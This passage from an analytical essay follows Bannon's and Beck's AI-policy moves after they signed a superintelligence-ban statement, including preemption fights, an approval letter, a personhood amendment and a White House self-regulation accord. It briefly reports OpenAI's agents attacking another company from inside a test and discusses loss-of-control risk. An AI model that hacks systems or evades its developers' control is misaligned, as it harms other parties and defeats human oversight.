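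Allies with different fears can be won away by concessions that address only those fears. Leicht expected jobs, inequality and dislike of big technology companies to crowd out safety in any popular movement, and he preferred small groups with narrow causes. The commenter dr_s thought that much of the hostility at NatCon arose because AI models had the wrong politics, which a company could fix by training one that preached "reactionary gospel". He would sooner trust the Catholic Church than Trump's movement, which he said had a "single point of failure" because many of its members would drop the cause if Trump decided that AI was good.

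Miller asked in reply how many Trump supporters dr_s had talked to. It was a reasonable question, and dr_s admitted that he was relying on quotations from the conference and the movement's past behaviour. His suspicion also fits Bannon less well than it fits the movement, because Bannon was attacking transhumanism years before anyone could chat with a "woke" AI model. There was less evidence about Bannon's loyalty to Trump. He had helped to defeat a measure that Trump's AI adviser wanted, but Trump stayed out of that fight, so Bannon had not yet had to choose between Trump and his own position on AI.

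## What did Bannon and Beck do after signing?

Both men kept warning about AI, but neither seems to have campaigned much for the prohibition. Over the next thirteen months, Bannon defended state AI laws, asked Donald Trump to require companies to get approval for their most powerful models, and demanded that America cut China off from the technology. Beck proposed a constitutional amendment, praised what AI tools could do for ordinary people, and told his audience that nobody would ever control a superintelligence.

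### Chips and nail salons

A week after signing, Bannon returned to the subject of China, accusing Wall Street and Silicon Valley of arming the Chinese Communist Party with chips, money and AI in a clip from 29 October (RealAmericasVoice, *BANNON*, 2025). On 6 November he complained that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involves more regulation than the whole of AI (RealAmericasVoice, *BANNON ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, 2025).

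The nail salon comparison is essentially the same as Max Tegmark's restaurant comparison, and both are weak arguments for a ban because such a business can open once it has its licence.

A January 2026 interview with Joe Allen was titled "Build the AI Wall", after Trump's slogan about the Mexican border. That month Bannon also discussed the White House's divisions over AI with Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a correspondent for the conservative Daily Signal. Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, summarised the segment. Mitchell described four coalitions competing for Trump's attention. One, led by the investor Marc Andreessen, wanted faster development. The other three opposed it because of concerns about jobs, Chinese influence, and harm to children. Bannon called the dispute "by far the most vicious and probably most important fight"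 he had seen in Washington.

None of the four coalitions had formed around the danger of a machine escaping control. Mitchell was describing the White House, not Bannon's own beliefs, so his account mainly shows which fears had organised support there. But it helps explain Bannon's choice of subjects, because a broadcaster who wanted to affect Trump's decisions had allies on jobs, China and children, and apparently very few on superintelligence.

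### Trump's order against state laws

Trump stayed out of the fight when the Senate voted down preemption in July 2025, but on 11 December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, and directed officials to draft a national law that would override the states' rules, except those on child safety.

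Bannon attacked the order the same day on GETTR, a social network popular with Trump's supporters. According to Inquisitr's *Steve Bannon Says MAGA Will Turn on Trump Over Latest Executive Order*, he called it "entirely unenforceable" and said it followed "two humiliating face plants" in Congress. These were the Senate vote and a failed attempt that autumn to add preemption to the annual defence bill. He accused "tech bros" of turning Trump's base against him "while they line their pockets".

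He was partly right about enforcement. A president can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to obey the existing ones. But a lawsuit or the loss of a grant can discourage a legislature from passing new laws, even if the government never wins in court. Trump gave reporters the usual case for the order and did not address Bannon's complaint. He said "there's only going to be one winner" in AI, and that it would be the United States if the country was unified.

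Bannon had now opposed something Trump had personally signed, which removes some of the doubt about whether he would keep his position on AI in a conflict with the president. But he was careful to blame technology investors, who he said were misleading Trump, rather than Trump himself.

The episode is weaker evidence that Bannon was acting on the statement. Inquisitr describes the state laws at stake, in California, Colorado, Texas and Utah, as limiting the collection of some personal data and requiring more openness from companies. No such law would stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The prohibition would also work better as a single federal rule than as fifty different ones, so a signer could support preemption if Washington replaced the state laws with something strict. Bannon's best argument was that Washington was offering no strict replacement.

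### Asking for government approval

In March 2026 FLI published a declaration of 33 principles for what it called a pro-human approach to AI. Under these principles, humans must stay in charge of AI, people should keep their agency and liberty, and companies should be accountable for the effects of their products, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The declaration also calls for avoiding concentrations of power, as Curi noted in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). The 2025 statement did not, so the declaration fits Bannon's complaints about oligarchs much better. But a principle can be even harder to enforce than a vague prohibition, because it doesn't specify what anyone must stop doing.

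Two months later Bannon was one of more than 60 Trump allies who signed a more specific letter, asking Trump to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them, Axios' *Scoop* reported. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter, and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser also signed. It called for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous systems, and compared them to nuclear technology and aviation. It praised Trump's leadership and criticised "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public.

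Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level". It went further than his earlier complaints because it named a duty that officials could write into law. It also covered existing and forthcoming models, whereas the statement covers only a kind of system that nobody had built.

On superintelligence, however, the letter asked for much less. Companies would need approval to deploy a model but not to build one. A government test is little help if the system escapes while its developers are still working on it, and two months later OpenAI's agents attacked another company from inside a test. The letter also mostly listed dangers from people using AI to design biological weapons, break into infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Those are good reasons to require a licence, but a model could pass every such test by refusing criminals' requests and still resist its own developers.

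The letter also left the decision to the government, whereas the statement had required agreement from both a broad range of scientists and the public. In May 2026, the administration wanted companies to move quickly. According to Axios, the prevailing White House view was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and overturning most state laws. Even officials who supported testing had backed away from having the government approve models. The White House was considering several ways to tighten its rules, but it did not give Axios a direct reply to the letter.

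### Beck's amendment

In December 2025, Beck made his most distinctive proposal, a constitutional amendment to stop AI from gaining legal personhood. A legal person, which need not be human, can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Companies already have this status.

The amendment follows naturally from what Beck had told his listeners in June, that a machine could never love or repent. It might also help people a little in keeping control of AI, because it would stop an AI system from lawfully gaining power by owning money and hiring people in its own name. But a system that directed a company through a cooperative human owner could use the company's rights instead. And a rule about ownership would do little to restrain an AI system that people could no longer shut down.

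The amendment also would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, which makes it an odd use of effort. Amending the Constitution is the most difficult legal change in the American system, requiring two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, while Congress could prohibit superintelligence with an ordinary law. Beck sought an amendment to settle what a machine is, but he asked only for signatures on whether to build superintelligence.

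Beck also had his own AI product, which he used. This was consistent with the statement, whose preamble welcomes AI tools, and in June he had called AI a tool. The product gave him a commercial reason to distinguish such tools from superintelligence for his listeners, though he didn't always do so.

### Preparing for what he wanted to ban

In March 2026 Beck responded to Elon Musk's prediction that AGI would arrive that year. He defined AGI as a system "smarter at everything than any human is", according to Blaze Media's *Elon Musk dropped a bloodcurdling AI bombshell for 2026* (2026). That is very close to what the statement calls superintelligence. He told listeners, "We have got to prepare for this," five months after asking them to help prohibit such a system.

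A person can reasonably oppose superintelligence and still prepare for it, but Beck's preparations were about income. He was "dead set against" a universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone), which he called a modern version of bread and circuses. He cited writing about a "useless class" by Yuval Noah Harari, who had also signed the statement, as part of what globalist elites were planning. Beck preferred the economist Milton Friedman's idea of a negative income tax, under which the government tops up the income of anyone who earns less than a certain amount and abolishes most other welfare.

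The difference between the two schemes depends on people having jobs. Suppose the threshold is $40,000 and the government makes up half of any shortfall. Someone who earns $30,000 gets $5,000, and someone who earns nothing gets $20,000. If machines leave most people without earnings, as Beck warned, most people get the same $20,000 every year, and his alternative becomes much like the basic income he rejects.

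Beck made his strongest comments about control in May, in an interview with his fellow Blaze host Allie Beth Stuckey. "You're never going to be able to control it," he said of superintelligence, and he compared every possible safeguard to a baby gate. According to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck* (2026), Stuckey asked him how to stop it, and he cited an acquaintance, a senior figure in technology, who expected governments to forbid superintelligence as it got closer. If developers refused to comply, the acquaintance thought, countries such as Russia and China might start killing people who wanted to build it. Stuckey called this a terrifying process and asked whether it was the only way.

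Beck was passing on a prediction, not recommending murder. The prediction is a much darker form of Tegmark's argument, since both rely on authoritarian governments fearing a machine that might take their power. Stuckey's question was an obvious opportunity for Beck to mention the prohibition he had signed, which offers governments a lawful way to do the same thing. The prohibition doesn't appear in Blaze Media's article, but that is fairly weak evidence about Beck, because the article advertises a video and ends before his answer.

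A few days later Beck was much more cheerful. Andreessen had claimed on Joe Rogan's podcast that AGI already existed, and Beck treated the claim as critical information. Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that a small company could now compete with giant corporations and that a single mother could get free tutoring and legal explanations. "The upside of this is staggering," he said. His main fear was that people who had never learned to think critically would follow whatever AI told them.

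Andreessen's evidence was that the latest chatbots beat top experts in many fields. In March, Beck had set a much higher standard, defining AGI as a system better than everyone at everything. By changing the definition, he could announce in June that AGI had arrived, even though none of the consequences he had predicted had happened. It was also strange for Beck to rely on Andreessen, who invests in the technology and so had a financial reason to praise it. Bannon's programme had described Andreessen as the leader of the opposing side.

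In late July Sam Altman said that humanity was now "in the singularity", and Beck took this seriously too. In Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026), he proposed first keeping China from controlling AI, and then having communities bargain hard over data centres. But he had said in May that nobody can control a superintelligence, which would include China. He may have meant ordinary AI, which China certainly can control, but that was confusing in a warning about the singularity.

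Beck again drew on religion in an undated Blaze Media article, *Glenn Beck spots a chilling pattern in AI*. He compared AI to the Tower of Babel and to a story from the Book of Enoch in which angels taught people metalworking, medicine and astrology before they were ready. In his telling, what the angels taught was true, but it ruined the earth. "The crime was the calendar," he said, because people received the knowledge too early and had not earned it.

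Beck's reading is more favourable to the statement than Allen's view that building a greater mind is blasphemy. If the fault is in the timing, a delay is the right response, and the statement calls for a delay until two conditions are met. But Beck drew different conditions from scripture. The verse he quoted from Malachi promises to turn the hearts of fathers and children to each other, and the article stresses that it doesn't mention rulers or laws. A listener who took the verse as practical advice would spend time with his family, which wouldn't slow down any AI laboratory.

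### Bannon follows Sanders on stage

On 15 September 2026 Bannon spoke at FLI's "Pro-Human Assembly" to nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke immediately before him. The timing was good for FLI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned earlier that month with a warning about increasingly capable systems. Dario Amodei had then called for slowing the development of more powerful models, with support from Altman and Musk.

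Trump had replied on Truth Social the day before the assembly, writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a more conventional argument, telling CNN that a moratorium would let China get ahead.

Sanders's speech was close to the statement Bannon had signed. He talked about AI surpassing human intelligence and escaping human control, complained that the public had almost no say, and announced a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligence. He planned to introduce it the following week with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. He also wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI.

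Bannon agreed with Sanders about the companies. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," Curi quotes him as saying. But he also told the audience, "We're not doomers," and his priority was China. He wanted the United States to "quarantine" all AI from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home. That meant no chips, no stolen technology and no Chinese nationals in American laboratories. WKAR saw little sign that he and Sanders agreed on how to regulate AI.

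At an event held by the organisation that wrote the statement, Sanders argued for the statement and Bannon mostly made a different argument. Sanders's bill was stricter than the statement because its ban was permanent, with no conditions for lifting it. Bannon could have declined to support the bill for that reason, but neither Curi nor WKAR reports him saying so.

The demand to expel Chinese researchers could also help Chinese AI. WYSO, an Ohio radio station, cites a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Years later, 87 of them were still there. If the United States expelled them, many would presumably look for work at Chinese laboratories. The United States made a similar move in 1955, when it deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist it suspected of communism. He went on to lead China's missile programme. Expelling researchers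 would, however, make it harder to steal secrets from American companies.

### "I want to shut it down"

Bannon explained his views more fully in an interview with NPR's Steve Inskeep, described in WYSO's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). He said of Trump's position, "This is one we're going to have to disagree on." He wanted immediate executive action on AI while Congress worked on longer-term laws. He also said the technology had "some real upsides".

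WYSO reports that he wanted regulation but "not a halt to American AI development". The same article says he had demanded a slowdown to give the government time to write rules. These positions can be consistent, but it is unclear from the interview what American companies would have to do less of. He was much clearer about Chinese AI, saying "I want to shut it down." He thought America could do this because it gives China everything, and that "we can then take our time" over a regulatory system, perhaps one like the Atomic Energy Commission.

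Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and gave it ownership of the country's nuclear material and control of its weapons production. The commission developed the hydrogen bomb, and private companies could build reactors under licence only after the law changed in 1954. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress broke it up in 1974, largely because of that conflict. Dean Ball's main objection to the statement was that it would lead to an official body with a monopoly on building superintelligence. An agency modelled on the early Atomic Energy Commission would be about as close to that as American history offers. Bannon may only have meant a strong regulator, in which case the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the safety work, would be the better comparison.

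Bannon also distrusted the companies that were now asking for a slowdown. He said new rules could give the largest laboratories a "moat" against competitors and let them shift financial risk onto the public. His old enemy David Sacks had accused Anthropic of much the same thing in October 2025. Unlike Sacks, Bannon still wanted rules.

The suspicion is reasonable, because if everyone slows down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. But licensing also favours large companies, so Bannon's own solution would protect them from competition too. A request can also be self-interested and still be good. Someone who mainly feared loss of control would probably accept the companies' offer, try to make it binding, and worry about their motives later, whereas Bannon's response fits someone who mainly feared the owners.

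### Does this fit the signature?

Strictly speaking, Bannon didn't contradict the statement. It applies only to superintelligence, so a signer can want to prohibit that and still oppose a halt to American AI development. A signer can also support both an embargo on China and a ban on superintelligence at home.

Bannon wanted to cut off China before regulating American companies, but the statement covers both. An embargo would slow Chinese companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If America took its time over regulation, one of its own companies might build a superintelligence before the rules existed. A signer who wanted to avoid this would need an American prohibition no later than the embargo. Bannon's order makes more sense if the main dangers are Chinese power and unaccountable companies, because a good law could still address those if it came late, but it couldn't undo an irreversible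 accident.

The proposals of that year differ a good deal in what they would restrict and who would decide.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The statement, October 2025 | Building superintelligence | Scientists and the public |
| Letter from Trump's allies, May 2026 | Releasing potentially dangerous models | The government |
| Sanders's planned bill, September 2026 | Building superintelligence | Nobody, since the ban is permanent |
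| Bannon to NPR, September 2026 | Chinese AI first, then American AI under rules not yet written | Possibly a new federal agency |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing outright; companies promise controls and audits | The companies, their boards and outside auditors |

Only the measures in the first and third rows would forbid a company to build superintelligence. Bannon signed the first but worked for the second and fourth. His description of what he wanted didn't include the prohibition, even as a distant goal, which would weaken any claim that he backed milder measures because they were all he could get.

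### The companies agree to police themselves

On 29 September, two weeks after the assembly, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company would have internal controls to monitor its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Trump praised "tremendous self-regulation", according to CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI*. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster".

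The accord falls far short of the May letter because the government approves nothing and the commitments are voluntary, though it says that turning the steps into law may make sense later. It comes closer than the letter did to addressing loss of control. The letter concentrated on what people might do with a finished model, while the accord covers monitoring during training as well as deployment, and one of its aims is that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A company could still build a superintelligence under the accord, as long as an auditor reviewed it.

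Neither CBN nor The Western Journal quotes Bannon or Beck on the accord. Beck's outlet published a column, *the landmark new AI agreement is shockingly uneventful*, which argued that "laws will not save us" and that people who try to slow AI with new laws misunderstand the problem. That argument should not be attributed to Beck, but its publication shows that his company had not adopted the statement as an editorial line.

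CBN calls Sacks the "former" AI and crypto czar, so he had left that post by the time of the signing. Bannon had named him as one of the dangerous men of AI and might have counted his departure as a success. But CBN gives no reason for the departure, and there is no good evidence that Bannon helped cause it. The policy also remained after Sacks left. He defended the accord as something that didn't require new legislation or a new international agreement, and the administration took the same position.

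### Elections and Nvidia

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. At a Reuters conference in New York, Bannon blamed the Republican defeat on the war in Iran and unfinished promises on deportations and H-1B visas, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Reveals Messy Stephen Miller Prediction*. He didn't say that AI had already become a major campaign issue, though he had predicted in 2025 that lost jobs would make it one in the 2028 campaign. Trump had announced on 6 November that Stephen Miller, his hard-line adviser on immigration, would become chief of staff. Bannon expected this to bring back "hardcore MAGA policies", but the article doesn't record him naming AI regulation as one of them.

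Bannon's attention to AI that autumn went largely to Nvidia, whose chips most developers use to train their models. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened. RadarOnline's *Steve Bannon Questions Donald Trump's Intervention* (2026) quotes Bannon asking on *War Room* that day whether Trump's intervention amounted to nationalising the company. When his guest said that AI was important to American dominance, Bannon agreed and said the way to achieve it was simple: "Don't sell the chips to your enemies."

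On 1 December Huang told a congressional inquiry that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips into China, though he said he didn't know how. The next day Bannon called chips "the central issue of our national security" and a "second kind of nuclear weapon", according to RadarOnline's *Steve Bannon Brands Washington a 'Dumpster Fire'* (2026). RadarOnline is a tabloid that favours stories about conflict, but the quotations match what Bannon had been saying elsewhere since the previous October.

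By the time Bannon compared AI to nuclear weapons, he had moved far from Tegmark's argument. A country that thinks of AI as a nuclear weapon wants to have it and to keep it from its enemies. Tegmark argues that a superintelligence would defeat whoever built it, so the United States could not become dominant by building one. Bannon could accept both ideas, applying the first to the chips of 2026 and the second to superintelligence, but on *War Room* that week he argued only for the first.

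### What changed in policy

Very little of what Bannon asked for had happened by December 2026. Trump's order against state laws was a defeat for Bannon, and the White House had not accepted government approval of models. Bannon wanted to cut China off, but Washington still licensed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to the country, and Trump had met Xi to discuss AI safety. As of September, Sanders had only promised his bill, and the House was preparing to vote on AI but was concerned with shielding households from the electricity costs of data centres.

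If populist pressure had an effect, it was most likely the accord. Axios had predicted in May that Trump's allies would become harder for the White House to ignore, and four months later Trump signed a document about controls and audits, even though he had just called the danger a hoax. But the companies' own warnings are a simpler explanation. Their leaders had called for a slowdown less than three weeks earlier, CBN connects the deal to warnings from the industry, and the accord contains the kind of commitments that companies offer when they hope to avoid a law. If the populists had shaped it, it would probably have included some role for government approval.

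On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that could matter later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The name seems to reflect an order Trump had signed days earlier, which told the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", rather than any agreement with FLI.

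Bessent contributed to *War Room* for three years, and Bannon describes him as the cabinet member he is "closest to and fought for", according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Floats Wild-Card 2028 Candidate*. Bannon can therefore probably put his case to someone who helps decide American AI policy. There is no sign yet that Bannon has persuaded him to support a prohibition, and Bessent's stated aim in November was to stay ahead of China.
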